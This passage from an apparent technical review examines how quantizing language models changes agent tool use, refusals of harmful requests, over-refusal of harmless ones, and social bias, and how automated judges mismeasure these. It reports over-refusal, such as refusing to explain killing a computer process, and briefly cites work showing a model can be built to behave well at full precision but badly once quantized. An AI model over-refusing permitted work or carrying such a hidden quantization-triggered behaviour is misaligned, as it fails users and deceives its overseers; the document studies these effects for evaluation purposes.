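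The measured loss can also depend on the scoring. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit builds of two small models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the 8-bit Llama build was 28.3 points ahead of the 4-bit build over the whole process. The two were equal when only the tasks that both could complete without a tool failure were counted. When Hu rescored the whole process with strict enforcement of the output format, the 8-bit build was 15 points behind.

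*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent benchmark can miss damage at individual steps. Its agents handled simulated customer-service requests, with 456 conversations for each version of a model. On telecoms problems, a 4-bit build of Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4, almost the same as the original's 66.7. But 38.3 per cent of its calls went to tools it did not have, compared with 19.5 per cent for the original. Nearly all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for a phone's aeroplane mode.

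The quantized build's score stayed close to the original's because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per conversation. The build averaged 3.6 failed calls and the original 1.5, but each still succeeded in 55 per cent of the conversations in which a call failed. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same conversations with only two failures allowed, the gap grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Even two failed calls may be too many for an agent that sends payments or deletes files.

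Damage this large was unusual. Only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise in wrong-tool calls at 4 bits, and in the other case the rate rose only from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of calls. There was no significant rise at 8 bits. A model's error rate before quantization helps predict the damage, but not reliably. Qwen-3.6 models rarely called the wrong tool, and quantization hardly changed that. But another Gemma-4 model called the wrong tool in 19.3 per cent of its calls before quantization and 23.1 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance.

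Showing the damaged build the list of its tools after each failed call, and asking it to correct the mistake, cut the share of calls to missing tools from 38.3 to 2.9 per cent. Its score rose to 71.3, higher than the original build's score without this help.

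## Does a quantized model still refuse the same requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help defrauding pensioners. Tests of mathematics, coding or tool use don't measure refusal, so a quantized model can match the original's scores on all of them and still comply with harmful requests that the original refused. It can also start refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer because of the word "kill". Tests should include both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

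Research cited by Kaya suggests that the first few tokens of a reply largely settle whether a model refuses, and that a single direction in its activations controls much of this behaviour. A small quantization error that affects those tokens or that direction could therefore change the whole reply. Yet some audits of quantized models find fewer refusals, some find more, and others find little change.

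In November 2026 Kaya tested two explanations for the disagreement. One is that each model reacts in its own way to any disturbance of its weights, so audits of different models disagree. The other is that the change in behaviour depends on the exact rounding errors in a build, so even two builds of the same model could behave differently.

### Replies change even at 8 bits

Kaya gave the same prompts to three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and to their quantized builds. Another language model, the judge, labelled each reply as complying or not. A flip here is a change in that label between the original model and a build on the same prompt.

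The 8-bit builds predicted text about as well as the originals, but they worded 65 to 93 per cent of their replies differently, and 3 to 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled, so the net shift was never more than 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few refusals turning into compliant answers are therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model less safe. Kaya looked instead for net shifts at 4 bits that the 8-bit builds did not show.

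### More cautious, but no better at judging

Kaya's main test of ordinary use consisted of 400 harmful requests worded to get round a model's refusals. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of them and its 4-bit build with 34.8 per cent, a drop of 10.3 points. Only the original complied with 54 of the requests, and only the 4-bit build complied with another 13. The 8-bit build showed no significant change. There was also a drop at 4 bits, of 7.2 points, when a second judge labelled the replies as safe or unsafe.

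This might seem to make the build safer. But it also refused more of the harmless requests written in a similar style.

| Requests | Original did not comply | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| 400 harmful | 220 (55.0%) | 261 (65.2%) |
| 210 harmless, similar style | 20 (9.5%) | 32 (15.2%) |

The quantized build refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, but it was no better at telling them apart. Refusals rose by 10.3 percentage points for harmful requests and 5.7 for harmless ones. A general increase in caution would probably produce the same pattern, because the original refused about half of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of about 1.5 for harmful requests (from 220:180 to 261:139) and 1.7 for harmless ones (from 20:190 to 32:178). The harmless comparison is less certain than the main result, because Kaya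 had not planned it in advance and it depends on a net change of 12 replies. On 250 plainly worded safe questions, the build refused about as often as the original.

The 400 requests were new to the study. On an earlier set of 200, used to develop the test, Llama's drop had been 14.5 points, and the 4-bit Qwen3-4B had complied 10.0 points more often than the original model. On the new requests, Qwen3-4B's increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Effects that researchers pick out because they look large often shrink when retested.

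Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on these requests, but it shifted in the other direction in a separate test of how easily a model's refusals give way. According to the judge, the share of harmful replies rose from 18.0 per cent for the original to 24.2 per cent for the 4-bit build. Kaya's own labels gave a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The other two models showed no significant shift in this test.

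### Fake rounding errors

Kaya changed the weights of two models by as much as the 4-bit build had, but in a different pattern, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The earlier four-weight sum illustrates the method. Weights of 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 and inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3 originally gave a sum of 0.28.

| Version | Change to each weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|
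| 4-bit build | 0, +0.03, −0.02, −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Errors reversed | 0, −0.03, +0.02, +0.04 | 0.36 |
| Errors halved | 0, +0.015, −0.01, −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Errors shuffled | −0.04, −0.02, 0, +0.03 | 0.29 |

The shuffled errors are as large as the real ones but fall on different weights, so their effect differs. For each model, Kaya made three versions with shuffled errors and three with random noise of equal size, as well as versions with the real errors reversed, halved and doubled. The next table shows the change in compliance rate for each version, in percentage points. The Qwen figures come from the test of how easily refusals give way, and the Llama figures come from the 400 harmful requests.

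| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the random versions complied about as often as the original, so a disturbance of this size does not seem to be enough by itself to make Llama more cautious. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and larger errors had a larger effect. The direction of each shift therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors, as the second explanation predicts.

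The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three with shuffled errors averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift would not reverse when the errors were reversed. Neither reversed version differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the 4-bit builds. Six random versions per model is a small sample.

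These results are evidence against using a general measure of damage to predict refusals. With half the 4-bit error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, but the typical probability it gave to each token of the original model's harmless replies fell by only about 0.5 per cent. A perplexity check would probably have missed the change. With the full 4-bit error, Llama lost the least predictive ability of the three models, yet shifted the most on the 400 requests. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than the other working 4-bit builds did, but left the model's refusals about as firm as before.

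The number of bits per weight doesn't determine how quantization affects refusals either. Two builds of Qwen2.5-3B both used 5.0 bits per weight. In the test of how easily refusals give way, the mlx-lm build complied 4.1 points more often than the original. The build in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format complied 1.2 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Because a model's behaviour depends on the exact errors quantization introduces, someone can also exploit them. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can be built to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

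Kaya tested small models that always output the most likely token, whereas deployed chatbots often choose tokens with some randomness. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled replies only from the test of how easily refusals give way, so the result for Llama's 400 requests depends on automated judges. The main judge missed much of the harm in the replies Kaya labelled. It found harmful content in 21.1 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while Kaya found it in 38.3 per cent, partly because Kaya and the judge treated replies cut off at the length limit differently.

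### Larger audits, larger changes

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 45 builds of six models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for each format, as measured by a judge model.

| Format | Builds | Largest change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
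| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |

A deployer who checked only text quality could easily have missed the drop in refusals. In nine builds, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by at least 10 points while a measure of how closely the output matched reference texts fell by less than 2 points or improved. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build dropped 68 points on a separate count of refusals, while its text-quality score rose by 8.

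Such a large gain in quality is odd, because rounding rarely improves a model that much. Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in different software from the llama.cpp formats, so the software or the way it presented prompts might have contributed to the contrast. The figures are good evidence that those builds, as run, refused far less often, but weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are inherently worse than Q4_K_M at preserving refusals.

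Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found no quantization method that was consistently safest across 66 quantized variants. In an early version of the study, which counted safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions, the ranking of two methods reversed between models. With 4-bit weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave 89.5 per cent safe answers under AWQ and 93.3 per cent under QUIK, a method that leaves some sensitive values unrounded. Mistral-7B did better under AWQ, with 83.1 per cent against 76.4 under QUIK. Before quantization, Llama scored 93.1 per cent and Mistral 84.8, so the better method for each model kept it within two percentage points of its original score.

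### What an audit counts

Audits can also disagree because they measure different things. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had been deliberately altered to remove its tendency to refuse. On their open questions, it gave safe answers 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 per cent for the ordinary model. Both scored 73.9 per cent on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety. The altered model could still pick out safe answers as well as the ordinary one, so an audit based on SafetyBench alone would have missed the difference in how safely they responded to open questions.

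Automated classifiers can also mistake broken output for unsafe output. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* that SmoothQuant, which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, made Gemma-7B produce invalid or irrelevant replies. Two automated classifiers counted every one as a successful attack. The researchers left this build out of their later comparisons, but an audit that included it would report a complete loss of safety, even though the model could no longer answer anything. Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem by giving human raters a separate category for errors. In a 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers rose from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent and errors from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent.

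Averaging over models can hide changes as well. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average rate of over-refusal was 18.6 per cent for the original models and 19.1 per cent for their 4-bit versions. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also changed significantly in two other models, rising in one and falling in the other.

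The effect of quantization on refusals also depends on the language of the request. Al Hakim and colleagues found that a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 78.7 per cent of harmful requests in English, down from 83.3 per cent for the original model. In Arabic, the share fell from 31.9 to 15.3 per cent, a much larger drop that an English-only audit would have missed.

### Where the results agree

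The audits conflict less when the builds compared have the same format and number of bits. At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant shift after correcting for the number of tests, and Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.6 points. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reported a largest change in over-refusal of 3.6 points, which was also not significant. SmoothQuant's failure with Gemma shows that 8-bit quantization does not guarantee stable behaviour, especially when the method also rounds the activations.

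Q4_K_M has also been consistent so far. None of Kadadekar's six builds changed by as much as 3 points, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of two others. But quantization changed 11.5 to 15.8 per cent of the individual labels in Kaya's tests, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six builds based on a wider set of safety results. Eight builds of small models are too few to show that the format is safe in general.

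Other 4-bit builds do not all shift compliance in the same direction. In Kaya's test, AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B comply 4.8 points more often, about the same increase as plain rounding caused, but did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B's behaviour on the 400 requests. GPTQ made that Llama model comply 5.2 points less often, whereas several of Kadadekar's GPTQ builds lost a large share of their refusals. Such variation would be expected if the exact rounding errors matter, because each method and choice of settings produces different errors.

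Larger drops in refusal rates are more common below 4 bits, though not universal, whether the weights or the key-value cache is quantized. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 3-bit cache cut DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests from 51.9 to 32.8 per cent but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 65.3 to 76.6 per cent. With a 2-bit cache, Llama's rate fell to 34.7 per cent and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 72.8 to 13.4 per cent.

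Examining a model's activations has not yet reliably shown whether quantization changed its refusals. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit errors, which changed the model's behaviour, shifted activations along the direction associated with refusal, but so did some errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build as in the original, including the builds that had lost many refusals. For now, checking whether refusals have changed requires giving the original and the quantized build the same harmful and harmless requests.

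### Can quantization preserve refusals?

Some proposed repairs change what quantization is designed to preserve. *Q-realign* (2026) keeps a model's activations for harmless requests close to their original values while pushing those for harmful requests further away, so the model can separate the two more easily. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety objective to the usual one of reproducing the original model's outputs, and reports better safety than competing methods when weights and activations both have 4 bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead patch a model's safety after quantization in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (2025).

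Another approach is to leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight the score

safety score = I_safe − β × I_gen

where I_safe measures how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of harmful requests are to a small change in that weight. I_gen measures the same for ordinary instructions, and β sets how much the second counts. They add a similar score for stereotypes, keep the 60 per cent of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests.

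| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

The improvement is large but takes a lot of memory. Storing 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, before counting scales and offsets. An 8-bit build uses less memory than that, and such builds have mostly kept their refusals without any protection. Protecting only 20 per cent of the weights would take about 6.4 bits per weight. In a separate English test with 20 per cent protected, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 4.8 per cent of requests, compared with 6.1 per cent for the original model, though its accuracy on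 SafetyBench fell from 76.5 to 73.8 per cent.

The protected Llama build gave far more safe replies than the original, and its score in Arabic rose by 57 points. This is also strange, because leaving weights unrounded should bring a build closer to its original. The build may have become more cautious in general, as Llama-3.2-3B did in Kaya's study. Al Hakim and colleagues found that it kept its general ability to follow instructions, but their safety tests did not measure how often it refused harmless requests.

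## Does quantization change how a model treats social groups?

A quantized model can refuse the same requests as the original model and still answer differently when a question involves someone's age, religion or race. Studies of language models have reached different conclusions about whether these changes increase social bias, largely because they measure different things.

Research on this question predates chatbots. In work from 2019 and 2020, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compressing an image classifier could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while sharply increasing errors on a small set of images.

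### New stereotypes at 3 bits

Several of the language-model studies use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is always "unknown". An invented example is a story about a rich student, a poor student and a missing phone, followed by the question of who took it. Naming the poor student follows a stereotype and naming the rich one goes against it, but the text supports neither answer.

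Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 of these questions to three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and sampled five answers to each. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit original never gave the stereotyped answer, and counted one as newly biased if a quantized version gave that answer at least once in five tries.

| Model | Questions with no stereotyped answer at 16 bits | Newly biased at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
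|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,642 | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11,176 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Chance could explain some of the smaller figures, because a model that rarely gives a stereotyped answer may give none in its first five tries. But it can't explain the 3-bit results, because the study's averages imply that the newly biased questions got the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten.

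This count includes only questions that became biased, so it would be above zero even for a build that had become less biased overall. Rath and Maliakkal give no count of questions that stopped being biased, but they say that far more became biased. They also say that on questions where the original model had given stereotyped answers, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8 to 70.6 per cent at 3 bits.

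As roughly estimated from the reported averages, new stereotyped answers made up about 10.9 per cent of all answers at 3 bits, and the stereotyped answers that disappeared made up about 4.3 per cent. The difference of 6.6 points is close to the reported overall rise from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent. This rise is only about 60 per cent as large as the new stereotyped answers alone would suggest.

The averages also show which answers replaced the lost "unknown" ones. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the two shares Rath and Maliakkal report.

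| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| The stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens a model's ability to withhold judgement, so that it falls back on stereotypes from its early training. The figures fit the loss of restraint well, but they fit the return to stereotypes less well. The lost "unknown" answers went to the two people in almost equal numbers, and the stereotyped share of answers that named anybody fell from 74 to 66 per cent. A model that guesses more often will give more stereotyped answers even if it doesn't rely more on stereotypes.

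They add that standard quality measures do not detect these changes. This claim is fair for the 4-bit Mistral model, whose perplexity rose by only 2.8 per cent while 5.6 per cent of its previously unbiased answers became biased. But Phi's perplexity rose by 83 per cent at 3 bits, which anyone checking it would have noticed.

### Changes that cancel out

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested five builds of each of ten models, which have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the builds have 4-bit weights and one has 8-bit weights. The 13 datasets contain about 85,000 questions. The model picks from fixed answers in nine of the datasets and writes freely in the other four.

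For ambiguous BBQ questions, they use the score

bias = (1 − U) × (2 × S / (S + A) − 1)

where U is the share of "unknown" answers, S the share naming the stereotyped person and A the share naming the other person. Since 1 − U equals S + A, the score simplifies to S − A. For Rath and Maliakkal's averages, it comes to 0.114 at 16 bits and 0.115 at 3 bits. The same answers therefore show a 38 per cent rise in stereotyping by one measure and no change by the other.

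The better measure depends on the harm in question. S − A shows whether a model leans towards the stereotype, but not how many people it wrongly singles out. If a model wrongly identifies rich students as thieves more often, S − A falls, even if it wrongly identifies poor students just as often as before.

Hua and colleagues calculated bias scores for each dataset, separately for categories such as age and religion where possible, and tested whether quantization changed each score by more than chance would explain. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4 per cent of the changes were significant. Increases and decreases were about equally common, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. Hua and colleagues cite two from 2023, one that found less bias after quantization and one that found mixed results.

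Quantization changed many individual answers even where the overall score stayed the same. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13 to 14 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased. In a set of multi-turn conversations, 21 per cent did, though that figure depends on an automated classifier whose accuracy on those conversations the researchers did not check.

As with other flips, the answers most likely to change were those the original model was uncertain about. Hua and colleagues tested this by training a small model to be less certain on BBQ questions, and more of its answers then changed after quantization. On a dataset about social stigma, where the models chose the "can't tell" option with near-certainty, fewer than 1 per cent of answers changed.

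On average, about 2 per cent of the 8-bit builds' bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the 4-bit methods. Larger models' scores were not consistently more stable than those of smaller models. Quantization also changed the models' ranking. In the multi-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-3B went from fifth least biased to least biased after plain 4-bit rounding, so a deployer who chose a model by the original models' scores might have chosen differently after testing the quantized builds.

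### Which groups gain or lose?

An overall score can also stay the same because one group fares worse and another better. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) therefore calculates a separate change for each group g,

ΔB_g = B_g(compressed model) − B_g(original)

where B_g is the model's average preference for stereotypes on the items about that group.

In a similar analysis of BBQ, Hua and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that became unbiased from the share that became biased. They report that bias rose by up to 18.6 points for some groups and fell by 14.1 for others. Their detailed results show that these two figures come from different models, although their introduction attributes both to one model. The 18.6-point increase was on questions about men in a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the 14.1-point decrease was on questions about short people in a 4-bit build of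 Qwen2.5-14B.

In the same build, bias on questions about women rose by 17.0 points, so the smaller model did not treat men worse to the benefit of women. The figure for short people comes from only 64 questions, and the figures for men and short people are both extremes picked from many groups and builds. Averaged over all 50 builds, bias rose by 1.6 points for men and fell by 1.1 points for short people.

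Qwen2.5-14B provides better evidence of opposite shifts within a single model. Averaged over its five builds, bias fell by 10.3 points on the questions about short people and rose by 11.0 points on 40 questions about Nigerians. Chance would not readily explain either change, although these groups too were chosen because their shifts were large.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found less difference between groups. They tested four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters under seven quantization settings, with weights of 3, 4 or 8 bits. Quantization mostly preserved the ranking of gender, race and religion by amount of bias. These broad categories give steadier results than 40 questions about one nationality, but they can hide harm to a small group.

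Their tests of decisions gave less consistent results. In one, the researchers compared how often a model predicted that men and women had a high income. The gap was 6.1 points for the original Llama-3.1-8B. It shrank to 0.4 with 4-bit AWQ and 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ, but grew to 9.9 with 3-bit AWQ and 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantization harms fairness overall, but acknowledge that there was no clear trend at 4 bits. This test used only 200 prompts, so a few changed answers could move the gap by several points.

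### Picking an answer and writing one

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that stereotyping could rise or fall after quantization, depending on how they measured it. One method compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability 73.4 per cent of the time, and its 3-bit AWQ build did so 66.7 per cent of the time, closer to the neutral 50. But on ambiguous BBQ questions, where the model had to write its choice, the bias score rose from 3.8 out of 100 for the original to 13.0 for the same 3-bit build. The 3-bit build of Qwen2.5-14B showed no such rise.

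They explain the conflict by showing that quantization lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence. A model that becomes less certain about everything will show a weaker preference for stereotypes, even if it is no fairer than before. The 3-bit Llama build also lost a lot of ability, with its score on the MMLU exam questions falling from 63.1 to 42.6.

The apparent improvement in toxicity needs similar caution, because a build that is worse at following instructions to write toxic text would get a better score. In one test, researchers prompted models to write toxic text about social groups, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 88.9 per cent for the original Llama model to 52.4 per cent for the 3-bit build. The researchers ruled out shorter replies as the main explanation, but another model rated fewer of the heavily quantized builds' replies as useful.

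Ferrara had models continue 160 articles that each opened with a claim about a group, to test whether they would contradict a stereotype. One article opened with the claim that parents who follow Cheondoism, a Korean religion, put their beliefs before their children's well-being. The original Qwen3.6-27B wrote that the religion had historically been a humanist movement for social justice. Bonsai-27B, the 1-bit model that Prism ML trained from Qwen, wrote that many of the children showed signs of social anxiety.

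Ferrara sampled five answers to each opening and had two language models, Claude and Gemini, label them. An answer counted as a rebuttal if it challenged or corrected the stereotype, or declined to continue. By Claude's labels, 85.6 per cent of the original Qwen model's answers were rebuttals, as were 63.4 per cent of the original Gemma-4-31B's. The share stayed within 5 percentage points of the original's in every build tested with at least 4.0 bits per weight. The table shows the changes at lower precision, in percentage points.

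| Model | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Answers that only repeated the opening | Change in rebuttals among other answers | Change in endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26% | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53% | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | 0.1% | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | 6% | −25.0 | +20.4 |

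The 2.79-bit Qwen build lost most of its rebuttals because it often wrote nothing of its own. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, but they lost different kinds of rebuttal. Bonsai declined to continue in only 2.9 per cent of answers, compared with 26.1 per cent for the original Qwen model, while Gemma's written corrections fell from 52.8 to 28.3 per cent.

The usual short tests would not have revealed this. The 2.22-bit Gemma build answered every ambiguous BBQ question correctly, slightly better than the original model, and Bonsai still refused 98.8 per cent of directly harmful requests. Each did worse on at least one other short test, so a deployer who ran several might have become suspicious, but none of those tests measured whether a model corrects a stereotype.

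The type of request also mattered. In a second test, people asked for advice, stories or social media posts that took a stereotype for granted. Gemma and Bonsai again rebutted the stereotype less often, by 13.4 and 11.6 points, but their endorsements rose by only about 2 points. Bonsai more often fulfilled the request without asserting the stereotype itself. Many of Gemma's answers reached the length limit, which makes its result harder to interpret.

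Ferrara's stable results at "3 bits" are compatible with Rath and Maliakkal's poor ones. Ferrara's "3-bit" builds store 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Rath and Maliakkal quantized in groups of 64, which uses about 3.5 bits per weight including scales and offsets. Ferrara tested no builds between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, and used much larger models.

Their 4-bit results are harder to compare. In the second test, Qwen builds with 5.2 to 8.5 bits differed from the original on 9 to 13 per cent of prompts, where a difference meant that only one of the two models endorsed the stereotype in any of its five answers. Random sampling alone would produce about that many differences. Hua and colleagues had each model give its most likely answer every time, so sampling could not cause the changes they counted. Someone using a chatbot that samples its replies would see some of this variation even without quantization.

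### Can a judge recognise bias?

Written paragraphs are harder to score than multiple-choice answers because the scorer has to judge whether a paragraph endorses a stereotype or only describes it. Researchers usually use another model to do this, and its mistakes can look like an effect of quantization.

For example, some answers only repeated the opening, whose stereotype came from the benchmark. Claude at first labelled 55 of these answers from the 2.79-bit Qwen build and 68 from the 2.27-bit build as endorsements, while Gemini labelled none that way. Ferrara then added a rule that such repetitions count as neither endorsement nor rebuttal.

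The rule doesn't specify which denominator to use. For the 2.27-bit build, endorsements rose by 0.3 points as a share of all answers, but by 10.7 points as a share of answers that continued the article. The first figure doesn't show that half the answers were useless, and the second excludes those answers. Reporting the share of every kind of answer, as Ferrara does, avoids this choice.

A human annotator also labelled 80 of the answers. When this sample was weighted to match the full set, the annotator found endorsements in 14.8 per cent of answers, Claude in 14.1 and Gemini in 21.2. Both judges overcounted rebuttals, with Claude finding them in 76 per cent of answers and Gemini in 63, against the annotator's 47. These errors matter less when one judge compares two builds, if it makes them equally often for both. The sample can't show whether the judges did so, because it contained no answers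 from Gemma or from either original.

Rebuttals still fell by 12.5 to 44.4 points in the four low-precision models when Ferrara counted only answers that both judges labelled as rebuttals. The rise in endorsements is less certain. Gemma's increase was 5.0 points using Gemini's labels and 16.9 points using Claude's.

Gemini's labels also changed from one day to the next. When it scored 150 answers again a day later, it changed its label for 24 of the 75 it had first labelled as endorsements. Ferrara suspects an automatic update to the software used to run it. An auditor who scored the original model one week and the quantized build the next might mistake such a change for an effect of quantization.

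Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to detect changes in answers after quantization, and had a graduate student check 200 before-and-after pairs. When the classifier reported a change, the student agreed 85 to 90 per cent of the time for short conversational replies, but only 40 to 55 per cent for two other kinds of writing, so the true rate of change for those two kinds may be about half the reported rate. Nobody checked the multi-turn conversations behind the 21 per cent figure, so the 13 to 14 per cent from the multiple-choice tests is better evidence.

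### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence is in English, but Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five quantization methods on a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. No bias score moved away from zero by more than 0.013, excluding the SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B, which produced mostly nonsense in their safety tests. The largest shifts were in Turkish. These fairness results are milder than their conclusion that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety".

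Those scores are positive for one direction of bias and negative for the other, so opposite changes can cancel out, as they do in English. On a French test of stereotyped sentences, five of the remaining 14 builds moved closer to neutral, eight moved further away, and one did not change. None moved by more than 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

The largest drop in fairness among the working builds was on an English test of toxic comments, where 4-bit AWQ lowered Gemma-7B's score from 0.487 to 0.412. The score averages several AUCs, and guessing would give 0.5, so the model could not do the task even before quantization. No build of the other two models lost more than 0.008.

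Ferrara's requests for advice, stories and posts covered eight languages. For Qwen, only the French results worsened steadily as precision fell. Endorsements rose by 6 to 7 points at 4.3 and 2.8 bits and by 14 points in Bonsai. But each language had only 40 prompts, and about five of the 96 comparisons between builds and originals would look significant by chance. Each language's prompts also concerned a different nationality, so the French result could be due to the stereotypes in those prompts rather than the language. No native speaker checked the non-English prompts or labels.

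### Rounding with bias in mind

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, changed what GPTQ tries to preserve. Their method uses pairs of texts that differ in the social group they mention, such as "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". If X₀ and X₁ are the inputs that a layer receives for the two texts, W its original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones, the method minimises

‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + α‖Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖²

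The first two terms keep the layer's outputs close to the original's, as ordinary GPTQ does. The third penalises any difference between the outputs for the two sentences, and α sets the weight of that penalty. A larger α should produce a model that treats the two sentences more alike but resembles the original less.

Proskurina and colleagues report that their 4-bit models showed less unfairness than the 16-bit originals and kept at least 90 per cent of their accuracy. A 10 per cent loss would be large for a 4-bit build, so a deployer would need to check how much accuracy a particular model had lost. The third term also reduces differences that the original already had, whether or not rounding made them worse. The method therefore partly removes bias from the original, and a build made with it may differ from the tested model by design.

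## Who decides what a model is for, and who answers for a change?

Quantizing a model or putting it to a new use means someone has to run new tests or answer for not running them. It is fairly easy to work out who that is for the bank's loan model, because the bank can state the model's purpose in a sentence. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose. Its developer may sell it for writing, coding and research, and customers soon find other uses.

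### One chat model, three answers

Suppose a company gives a chat model a job description and 200 CVs and asks it for a ranked shortlist. The developer tested the model on exam questions, programming and harmful requests, but never on choosing between job applicants. Whether this is off-label use depends on who sets the model's purpose.

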